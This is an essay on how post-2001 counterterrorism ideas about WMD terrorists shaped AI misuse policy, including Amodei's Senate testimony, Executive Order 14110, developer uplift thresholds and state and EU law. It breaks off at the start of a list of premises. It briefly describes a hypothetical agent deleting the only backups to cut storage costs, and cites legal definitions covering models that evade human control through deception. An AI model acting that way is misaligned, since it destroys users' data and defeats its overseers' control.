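# How Counterterrorism After 2001 Shaped Thinking About AI Misuse

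## Terrorism and weapons of mass destruction after September 2001

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the last of which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and that autumn someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and members of Congress. The American government came to see terrorists with WMD as one of the gravest dangers it faced. Officials and analysts had an account of who would attempt a WMD attack, what restrained those people, and what might remove those restraints. AI companies and governments later used much of that account to describe how people might misuse frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

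In the post-2001 template, a hostile person or small group lacks the skill for mass killing, and a new technology supplies it. The name is convenient, but its date is a little misleading. In *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), a history based partly on interviews with participants, Susan Wright found that Washington had accepted the danger of terrorists with biological weapons as "received knowledge" by the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, months before the attacks.

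### One name for four kinds of weapon

Member states of the United Nations adopted the term "weapons of mass destruction" in the 1940s for a list of weapons they hoped to outlaw. Such a list does not depend on how hard each weapon is to make or how many people it would probably kill. By the 1990s, American officials were using the term mainly for weapons that hostile states such as Iraq might acquire. When terrorism became a higher priority, they applied the term to terrorists too, "unaltered", as Wright puts it. Yet terrorist groups typically had neither the technology nor the money to make or deliver these weapons on a massive scale. Officials also use the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

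Jean Pascal Zanders (1999) argued in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that grouping these weapons with nuclear ones as "weapons of mass destruction" distorted judgement. Terrorists were most likely to use chemical weapons, while nuclear weapons were the most destructive. Grouping them made chemical weapons seem more destructive and nuclear terrorism seem more likely. Biological weapons fell between the two and were reputed to be both easy to get and able to kill on a huge scale. Analysts also measured difficulty against a nuclear programme, which made almost anything look cheap and easy.

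Zanders, who then ran a research project on chemical and biological warfare at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also criticized how analysts assessed the threat. A government knows very little about terrorist groups that may not exist yet, but it knows its own weak points in detail, such as unprotected ventilation systems, poor detectors and unprepared hospitals. He argued that analysts came to define the threat by those weak points and stopped distinguishing between what was possible and what was likely. Once a group had shown interest in a chemical or biological weapon, they more or less assumed it would succeed.

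### The fear before 2001

At the start of the 1990s, few people in Washington worried about terrorists using biological weapons. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in biology who advised the Pentagon, was an exception and had been raising the issue since at least 1985. He sat on the advisory panel for two reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1991 and 1992, which argued for defending civilians as well as troops against biological attack. According to Wright, neither President George H. W. Bush nor Congress acted on them. Most specialists agreed with Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead."

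On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. A month later, a conventional bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168. Zanders thought the attacks came so close together that people began to link chemical and biological terrorism with mass casualties, even though the conventional bomb had killed far more people than the sarin.

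On 21 June 1995 Clinton signed *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (1995), a White House directive with a section on terrorists and WMD. "There is no higher priority than preventing the acquisition of this capability", he wrote. The phrase carries slightly less weight because he had used it earlier in the document about arresting and prosecuting terrorists. But he also told the Defense Department, the FBI and the Department of Energy to give "high budgetary priority" to units that specialised in nuclear, biological and chemical incidents.

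The US government began regulating pathogens in the same period. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, a short official history, a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, illegally obtained the plague bacterium by mail order. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring rules on the transfer of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous to the public. The rules took effect in April 1997.

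In May 1998 Clinton signed a second directive, *Protection Against Unconventional Threats to the Homeland and Americans Overseas*. It argued that because no enemy could win a conventional war against the United States, enemies of every kind would look for other ways to attack, including using WMD against cities. An official summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists called the use of WMD by terrorist groups or criminal individuals "increasingly likely".

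By then the subject had a popular following. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) traced part of the Clinton administration's alarm to *The Cobra Event*, a thriller the president had read about a biological attack on New York. Clinton said the prospect of such an attack "keeps me awake at night", and his defence secretary, William Cohen, insisted that the question was when it would come, not whether. Eugene Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened* reported that Clinton asked Congress for $1.4 billion for protection against chemical and biological attack.

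Participants in this debate disagreed about why such attacks were so rare. At a symposium that Russo covered, Lederberg denied that a "lack of capability" explained their rarity. He attributed it to terrorists' experience and motives, which he thought were changing. Zanders, by contrast, thought that terrorists faced "enormous obstacles" in making such weapons and that anything they did make would probably be far inferior to a military version. The disagreement matters for policy because it affects how much danger a new technology would add. If Lederberg was right, it would add little, since the danger depended on what terrorists wanted. If Zanders was right, it might add a good deal, but only if it removed the obstacles that actually stopped people.

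### Policy from 2001 to 2008

The September 2001 attacks seemed to settle whether terrorists wanted to kill large numbers of people, since al-Qaeda clearly did. The anthrax letters, which killed five people, looked at the time like proof that terrorists also had the weapons, but the FBI eventually attributed the letters to an American government scientist. According to the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, writing in the CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy at West Point, officials then learned that bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, before the attacks. Mahmood drew him a sketch of a bomb, and bin Laden claimed to have fissile material, almost certainly falsely. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

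American forces found an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar in Afghanistan, apparently meant for anthrax and other agents, but they found no sign that al-Qaeda had ever produced any. Brookings' *Chemical and Biological Weapons* also reported that American intelligence officials believed the group would need help from foreign experts or governments to mount an effective programme.

The case for invading Iraq fits that belief closely. If terrorists could not make the weapons themselves, the danger lay in a state that might supply them. In October 2002 President George W. Bush told Americans that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists, and so attack the United States "without leaving any fingerprints". The reasoning was coherent, but Iraq had no such weapons by the time of the invasion in March 2003, and no alliance with al-Qaeda that would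 have let it pass them on. Bergen, in the CTC Sentinel, puts the deaths from the invasion and the civil war that followed at about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

Congress tightened the rules on pathogens. The 1996 law had covered only transfers between laboratories. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes could not reasonably justify. It also barred certain "restricted persons" from handling select agents, according to the NIH's *USA Patriot Act*. A second law, in June 2002, extended regulation to possession and use. It also required security measures in addition to the existing safety measures, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *History of FSAP* (2023). The idea of guarding a short list of dangerous things and vetting the people who handle them has remained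 influential.

Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003 and signed it into law in July 2004. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for smallpox or nerve gas, because nobody buys them in normal times. The law let the government promise to buy a product up to ten years before it was ready, and Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the first decade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the government cancelled the first contract, $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, in 2006 after the company missed a milestone. Congress then created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to oversee the purchases. The government eventually committed about $3.3 billion of the money, and Congress moved nearly all the rest to earlier-stage drug development, basic research and preparation for pandemic influenza.

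Abroad, the main measure was the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted on 28 April 2004. Older treaties dealt chiefly with what states might possess, while Resolution 1540 concerns the "non-State actor", meaning a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It forbids every state to help such actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to make their attempts a crime and to control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export rules. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to make binding rules, as Chatham House explained in a briefing on the resolution. The duties therefore applied even to states that had never signed a particular weapons treaty.

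Terrorists' own efforts had little success in these years. In 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq, a group that the war had helped to create, set off a series of bombs packed with chlorine. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network behind the bombs, told Bergen that people died in the blasts but that "fortunately nobody is dying from chlorine". Bergen's survey in the CTC Sentinel, which extends to 2025, shows the same pattern. Even the Islamic State, which at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's, made only weak mustard gas.

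### The template as an argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning behind much of this policy runs as follows:

1. Some people want to kill very large numbers of others.
2. What mainly stops them is that they lack the skill.
3. New technology removes that lack.
4. A single success would be a catastrophe.
5. Therefore governments, and whoever else controls the technology, must restrict access to it.

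In a February 2004 speech, which Wright quotes at the start of her history, Bush said that terrorists would use WMD as "a first resort" and that the weapons were "becoming easier to acquire, build, hide, and transport". He warned that "a single vial" of a biological agent could let a few fanatics, or a failing state, menace even the most powerful countries. Sixteen months earlier, his argument had depended on Iraq supplying terrorists with the weapon. In the 2004 speech, terrorists no longer needed a state to supply it.

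The pathogen rules and Resolution 1540 restrict access, in line with the argument's conclusion. BioShield instead works by making a successful attack less catastrophic.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about skill. If few terrorists want this kind of weapon, or if those who do cannot keep a team together and hidden long enough to build one, making the knowledge scarcer would add little safety, and making it plentiful would do less harm than the argument implies. The record is compatible with several of these explanations. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century, of which only 27 were substantiated cases involving terrorists, even counting expressions of interest. Five of the 27 involved use or attempted use. A count that low could reflect difficulty or lack of interest. People who want to kill also have easier means. The gunman who attacked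 the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group, and he killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

Bergen thinks the same history supports the claim about skill. He argues in the CTC Sentinel that terrorists failed because "the barriers to entry were so high", and that AI and synthetic biology will probably lower them. He adds that the warnings now feel more credible because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. That is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but it is not evidence about which barrier stopped terrorists.

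### Four terms

Arguments about AI and terrorism use a small vocabulary, some of it borrowed from security work and some of it particular to AI.

A *threat model* states who might cause a harm, how they might do it, and what might prevent it. President Bush's October 2002 speech contained one, in which terrorists would attack the United States with a weapon from Iraq and only Saddam Hussein's choice not to supply it could prevent the attack. Stating the parts separately lets other people check each one.

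*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, which may be working exactly as the user wishes. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, according to the CTC Sentinel.

*Misalignment* is a fault in the AI system itself, which pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not want. For example, a company might ask an AI agent to cut its storage costs, and the agent might delete the only backups. Vetting the users would not prevent this, because none of them is an attacker.

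*Uplift* is how much an AI model improves a person's performance on a harmful task compared with the tools already available. Suppose that 20 in 100 novices can complete a step with a search engine, and 30 in 100 can complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points, regardless of how alarming the model's answers look. Few tests measure this directly. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, put questions about WMD to 27 AI models and found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, a result the CTC Sentinel published in July 2026. This result is relevant to uplift because it compares the models with existing sources, but it does not show what a person could do with the answers.

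## How the ideas reached AI laboratories and governments

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have described the misuse of AI in terms that American officials would have recognised in 2004. They may have inherited those terms, but they could also have arrived at them independently, since someone who knew nothing about al-Qaeda or Iraq could still worry that a murderer would learn something from a capable chatbot.

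Borrowed wording, borrowed methods, and shared people and institutions would all suggest that thinking about AI misuse drew on counterterrorism. Scholars who trace how manuscripts were copied look for shared mistakes, because two scribes will rarely make the same error independently. By that standard, the phrase "barriers to entry" is weak evidence. Economists use it for whatever keeps new firms out of a market, and anyone might independently extend it to whatever keeps a would-be attacker from getting a weapon.

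The grouping of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN is better evidence. Zanders had criticised such grouping as misleading in 1999, and it suits language models even less. A model mostly supplies knowledge, which matters a good deal for a biological weapon but much less for a radiological one, where the attacker's main problem is getting radioactive material. Someone who started from what models can do would have had little reason to group the two.

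### Amodei's testimony in July 2023

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described six months of work with unnamed biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm, he wrote, involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic and the experts found that the models of the time could supply some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that, unless developers added safeguards, models would "fill in all the missing pieces", which could "greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large-scale attack.

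This argument follows the post-2001 template almost step for step. Amodei also stated the template's central premise. According to The Washington Times (2023), he told senators that the need for specialised expertise was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". By saying "one of the things", he allowed for other safeguards, but the rest of the argument concerns only expertise.

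Anthropic's study tested what models could do. It did not test whether scarce expertise has prevented attacks, and no experiment on a model could, because that is a question about why people in the past did not attack. Amodei's written statement includes no history, not even a mention of terrorists, Aum Shinrikyo or the anthrax letters. The omission may mean that he reached the idea independently. But people also tend to leave out the history behind an inherited idea once they have stopped arguing for it. Wright made roughly this point when she called the danger "received knowledge" in the Washington of 2000.

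Amodei had also warned about cyber attack, chemistry and nuclear technology. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the other two witnesses as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both known for warning that people might lose control of AI. Yet Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) describes senators of both parties concentrating on a biological attack. Biological attack was the one danger raised that day that Congress had been legislating about since 1996.

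### From voluntary commitments to an executive order

Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made a set of promises to the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to "red-team" their most powerful new models, meaning that testers would deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. The companies would pay significant attention to how systems could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". That item covered biological, chemical and radiological weapons but not nuclear ones. The list also included cyber attack, models that copy themselves, control of physical systems, and bias, so the post-2001 template supplied only part of the agreement.

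On 30 October President Biden turned some of this into requirements. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), works across many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Biden's order gave three examples of those tasks:

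- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception

The October 2023 US executive order on AI defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the serious risks they could pose, and a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order's first example of such a risk was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which was already a concern in counterterrorism after 2001. The third example, a model evading human control through deception, did not involve a human attacker.

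The wording of the reporting rules is even closer to older security law. Companies had to tell the government about any tests they had run on lowering the barrier to "the development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons by non-state actors". A software engineer would more naturally write "users" or "criminals" than "non-state actors", but Resolution 1540 uses the term and lists similar acts: "develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use". The order also set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the threshold was 10^23 computing operations for those models and 10^26 for others.

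Biden gave the job of assessing AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the September 2001 attacks. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its 24-page report in April 2024, and the department released it that June, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted the report's warning about "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

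Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, gave a calmer account in an interview with Nover, published as *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*. She said AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors", but the work had left her "more sanguine" because the weapons were still hard to make physically and many steps lay between an idea and an attack. Her office wanted to give AI developers guidance built on "pathway defeat", which meant stopping an adversary at whichever step was easiest to block. It appears to have borrowed this method from American military planners, who already used the term for their own work against WMD programmes.

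Fewer people reached the same view independently than the resemblance between these documents suggests, because companies and officials were partly repeating each other's language. Callahan said on a podcast hosted by Audioboom that her office had talked to "every one of the major large language model developers". Her office then made recommendations that built on the companies' pledges of July 2023, according to the FedScoop headline *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

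President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later order, Executive Order 14409, whose cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary government oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence. By then, the language about non-experts and barriers was already in the companies' own policies and in foreign law.

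### Shared people and methods

OpenAI has been the most explicit about whom it consulted. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company wrote that it had worked early on with "leading experts on biosecurity, bioweapons, and bioterrorism", who helped shape its threat model, tests and rules for users. It had also worked with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, on how AI might help people doing laboratory work.

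RAND had studied terrorism since Brian Jenkins began its research on the subject in the early 1970s. Jason Matheny, its chief executive from 2022, had previously run the body that funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Amodei cited Matheny in his testimony as having raised similar concerns before the Senate in March 2023. Later that year, Matheny became one of the first trustees of the body that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in shaping Biden's executive order on AI.

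The consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out a large assessment of risky pathogen research for the National Institutes of Health before it worked with AI companies. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, had inspected suspected biological weapons sites in Iraq for the United Nations shortly before the 2003 invasion. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Anthropic had hired Casagrande to test its model Claude, and that he had briefed White House officials on the danger of AI misuse. Gryphon also helped OpenAI design an early study of whether a model assists with biological threats.

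People who had worked on terrorism and WMD brought their knowledge into AI companies. Their hiring does not by itself show that they also brought the picture of the unskilled attacker, because any company with questions about biological weapons would hire experts on them, whatever it already believed. OpenAI's account is stronger evidence, because in it the company credits these experts with shaping the threat model, not just answering questions about it.

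Methods are harder to trace. Red-teaming and threat models have a long history in computer security, so AI engineers did not need counterterrorism to learn them. Lists and vetting seem more likely to have come from the select agent rules. Anthropic now automatically filters dangerous requests in biology and chemistry, with exemptions for trusted users, and OpenAI has been developing fuller access for vetted institutions. But banks and pharmacies also restrict access to some things and check who is asking, so AI companies could have arrived at similar practices without borrowing them.

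### How developers word their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compared the biological thresholds of six member companies as of May 2025. It found "slight variations on the same core" threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum called this "non-expert uplift".

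The table paraphrases the latest wording from Anthropic and OpenAI, and an earlier version, from May 2025, of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer and threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
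| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model completes the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle | Not stated |
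| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Cause a mass-casualty event more easily, with help on scientific protocols | Not stated |

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, so the wording may soon change. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model had crossed the framework's highest threshold for cyber attack. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 and widened the description of the attacker to people with low to medium resources.

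OpenAI's Critical threshold contains the most specific borrowing in any of these policies. Its example of a highly dangerous new threat is one comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention created this category, which it calls Category A, around 1999 to help American hospitals and health departments prepare for bioterrorism. OpenAI would not have arrived at it by considering only what its models can do.

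An older Anthropic threshold, from May 2025, shows how a test's assumptions can reflect the template. The company judged a model by what attackers could achieve if they had funding and up to a year, "but no initial specialized expertise". This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of knowledge, but it assumes away most other obstacles that might stop a terrorist, such as a lack of money or patience.

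The Forum treated the agreement as settling little, warning that information alone may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials, and that nobody has defined "significant". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, makes a similar complaint about the High threshold, which could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The companies also did not fully agree, since Microsoft's lowest listed threshold concerns help to someone who already has a doctorate in the field. The six similar thresholds are much weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be, because the companies belong to the same forum and read one another's policies.

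The thresholds affect what companies release. OpenAI has said it will not release a model that reaches High until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how the company placed ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user, in that category as a precaution.

Anthropic has been shifting its focus away from the lone novice. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and the version in force that July concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. Both weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, instead of the earlier group of four. The company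 has some reason to look beyond novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work "could support biological weapons development".

### The same risks in law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. "Expert-level" describes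 the help, not the recipient, so the definition covers help given to a trained chemist as well as to a beginner.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of "critical harm". The bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and listed CBRN weapons alongside crimes a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

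The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. It does not define these risks by a number of deaths. The CBRN category includes accidents as well as deliberate attacks. It covers both significantly lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and a significant increase in the harm they could do, so it applies to capable attackers as well as beginners.

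In the European case, the wording can be traced from document to document. The American commitments of July 2023 referred to barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". That October, the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for AI developers that used the same four nouns in the same order but omitted the comma after "design". The introductory text of the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the four nouns, also without that comma. A phrase that American officials and companies had agreed on thus reached European law in about a year. The shared wording is good evidence of copying within AI policy, but it is not evidence of where the Americans got the idea.

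Companies also use their own definitions alongside the legal ones. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which means harm far beyond 50 deaths. The company handles SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

### Other reasons to focus on biology

COVID-19 probably contributed to these AI policies by making an existing fear of biological attack more persuasive. All of the policies date from after the pandemic, which killed millions of people and showed the policies' writers and readers how badly governments cope. Anthropic's policy concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. But President Bush was warning about "a single vial" sixteen years before the pandemic began, and people could not have learned about unskilled attackers from a pandemic that nobody launched as an attack.

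Earlier writing about human extinction is a more likely source of AI safety researchers' concern about engineered pandemics than counterterrorism, because many of them had read it. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 5% from superintelligent AI. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the same two dangers at the top of its list for the next hundred years, at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. Someone who came to AI through these works would already have been thinking about engineered pandemics, without any influence from the Department of Homeland Security.

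That tradition explains the scale of catastrophe in Anthropic's policy better than counterterrorism does, since no terrorist attack has come near that scale. But the two traditions were never fully separate. Ord discusses Aum Shinrikyo, and Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, well before he ran RAND.

People may also worry about biological weapons simply because they are dangerous. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so the harm can extend beyond the people an attacker reaches, and that would be true even without the attacks of September 2001.

 

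The harm a biological attack could do is a good reason to put biology first in AI misuse policies. But the policies also list chemical and radiological weapons, which cannot spread as a pathogen can, and many of their thresholds start with whether a model could help a novice. The influence of earlier counterterrorism thinking explains these two features better than severity does.

Warnings also came from AI research itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) pointed to researchers who had "inverted" an AI tool for discovering medicines and found thousands of potential chemical weapons. It also cited a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could plan and carry out chemistry experiments. Callahan said her office concentrated on chemistry and biology partly because she thought AI was further along in those fields, and partly because the Department of Energy was writing a separate,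 classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

Finally, biology may get attention because developers can test for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for the risks it tracks, including that the risk be "measurable". A developer can score a model's answers to hundreds of questions about laboratory work, but would struggle to score its effect on public trust. Such questions measure knowledge, however, and OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from knowledge to a weapon. If a developer already believes that lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, the convenient test will also seem the most important. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was investing in studies in which novices attempt harmless substitute tasks in a real laboratory, which come closer to testing that belief.

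## The superempowered individual

The AI companies' thresholds mostly describe a person who wants to cause a catastrophe but lacks the skill. Writers on technology began worrying about such people in the late 1990s, before the attacks of September 2001. Some of them used the term "superempowered individual" for a person who gains, through technology, destructive power that only states once held. At least one early version of the idea reached the AI industry without passing through any government.

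### From Friedman to Amodei

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman argued in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999) that globalisation had given individuals more power over states and markets than ever before. He described some of these people as "quite angry" and others as "quite wonderful". His examples were Osama bin Laden; Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines and credited email for her success; and Long-Term Capital Management, a small American investment firm that had placed enormous bets. In 1998 the United States fired 75 cruise missiles at bin Laden, which Friedman called "the first battle in history between a superpower and a super-empowered angry man" in *The Super-Story* (2002).

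None of the three was an individual acting alone. Bin Laden ran a network, Williams coordinated about a thousand organisations, and Long-Term Capital Management was a company. Cheap communication had made it easier for one person to lead many others, but the leader still needed them.

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) argued that individuals could cause mass destruction without an organisation. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, published the essay in Wired that April. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials, and that biological and chemical programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He was especially afraid of things that copy themselves because, unlike a bomb, which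 explodes only once, they could keep multiplying.

Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. The passage that troubled him most in Kurzweil's next book was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Thinking about Kaczynski reminded Joy of a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist", he wrote. Amodei later based an argument on the same idea, that people are safe partly because those who want to kill tend to have the wrong skills.

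The astronomer Martin Rees warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) that one person might soon be able to kill millions. He also worried about carelessness, and publicly bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has made the bet hard to settle. Rees's version of the danger is wider than the post-2001 template because it includes careless scientists who have no motive to do harm.

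The legal scholars Wittes and Blum (2015) treated the problem as political in *The Future of Violence*. Citizens give up some liberty to a state in return for protection, and a state that cannot protect them loses its claim to obedience. In Lawfare's *The Future of Violence*, a post introducing the book, they asked whether new technologies would leave the state "toothless in a sea of super-empowered smaller fishes". Reason's *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket*, a sceptical review in a libertarian magazine, highlighted the book's implication that people should worry less about "Big Brother" and more about "Little Brothers".

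Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its most exact form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. All the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an illustration, he imagined a history in which nuclear explosions turned out to be easy for anyone to produce. Three features of the present world would make such a discovery disastrous:

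- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes
- states cannot reliably solve global problems together
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom called those few the "apocalyptic residual". If no government can reduce their number to zero, the remaining options are to keep the technology from them or to put everyone under constant surveillance, which he discussed as a possible remedy. His hypothesis concerns what would happen if a weapon became cheap and easy enough, and is not evidence that biology or AI has already produced one.

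In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Audrey Kurth Cronin thinks digital technology resembles dynamite more than nuclear technology. Governments could restrict nuclear technology because it was expensive, difficult and secret, but they could not restrict dynamite in the same way because it spread through ordinary commerce. Individuals and small groups can now mobilise people, strike at a distance and combine complex systems, which once took a national army.

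Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) takes the heading of its section on destructive misuse, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy. Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and says it had "a profound impact" on him, though he rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of technology. This is unusually direct evidence of where an AI executive's ideas came from, and it points to a software engineer writing 17 months before the September attacks rather than to the counterterrorism officials of the Bush years.

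Amodei leaves out the sentence about "knowledge alone" when he quotes Joy, and his own claim is a little different. He worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that guides an ordinary person through a long process and helps when something goes wrong, much as technical support does for someone with a broken computer.

### Lone actors, insiders and groups

"Superempowered" describes how much damage a person can do. The other common labels for attackers describe how they are organised or what they have access to, so one person can fit several labels.

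A lone actor is a person or very small group that attacks without an organisation's support. Omar Mateen, the Orlando gunman, was one, but his guns did not give him a power once held only by states. An insider, such as Bruce Ivins at the American laboratory where he studied anthrax, has training and authorised access that other people lack. A small organised group, like the one that made sarin for Aum Shinrikyo, can divide the work and pool its money, but its members have to trust one another and keep quiet.

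A superempowered individual would need no colleagues or privileged access, only a technology that anyone can buy. No attacker on record clearly fits that description. Such a person would be hard to catch by the usual methods. Employers can vet insiders, and police can recruit informers within groups, but the company that runs an AI model might be the only party able to notice a person working alone with it. This is partly why people who worry about superempowered individuals tend to give AI companies so much of the responsibility for prevention.

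### Amodei's argument

Amodei's case in the 2026 essay has four premises:

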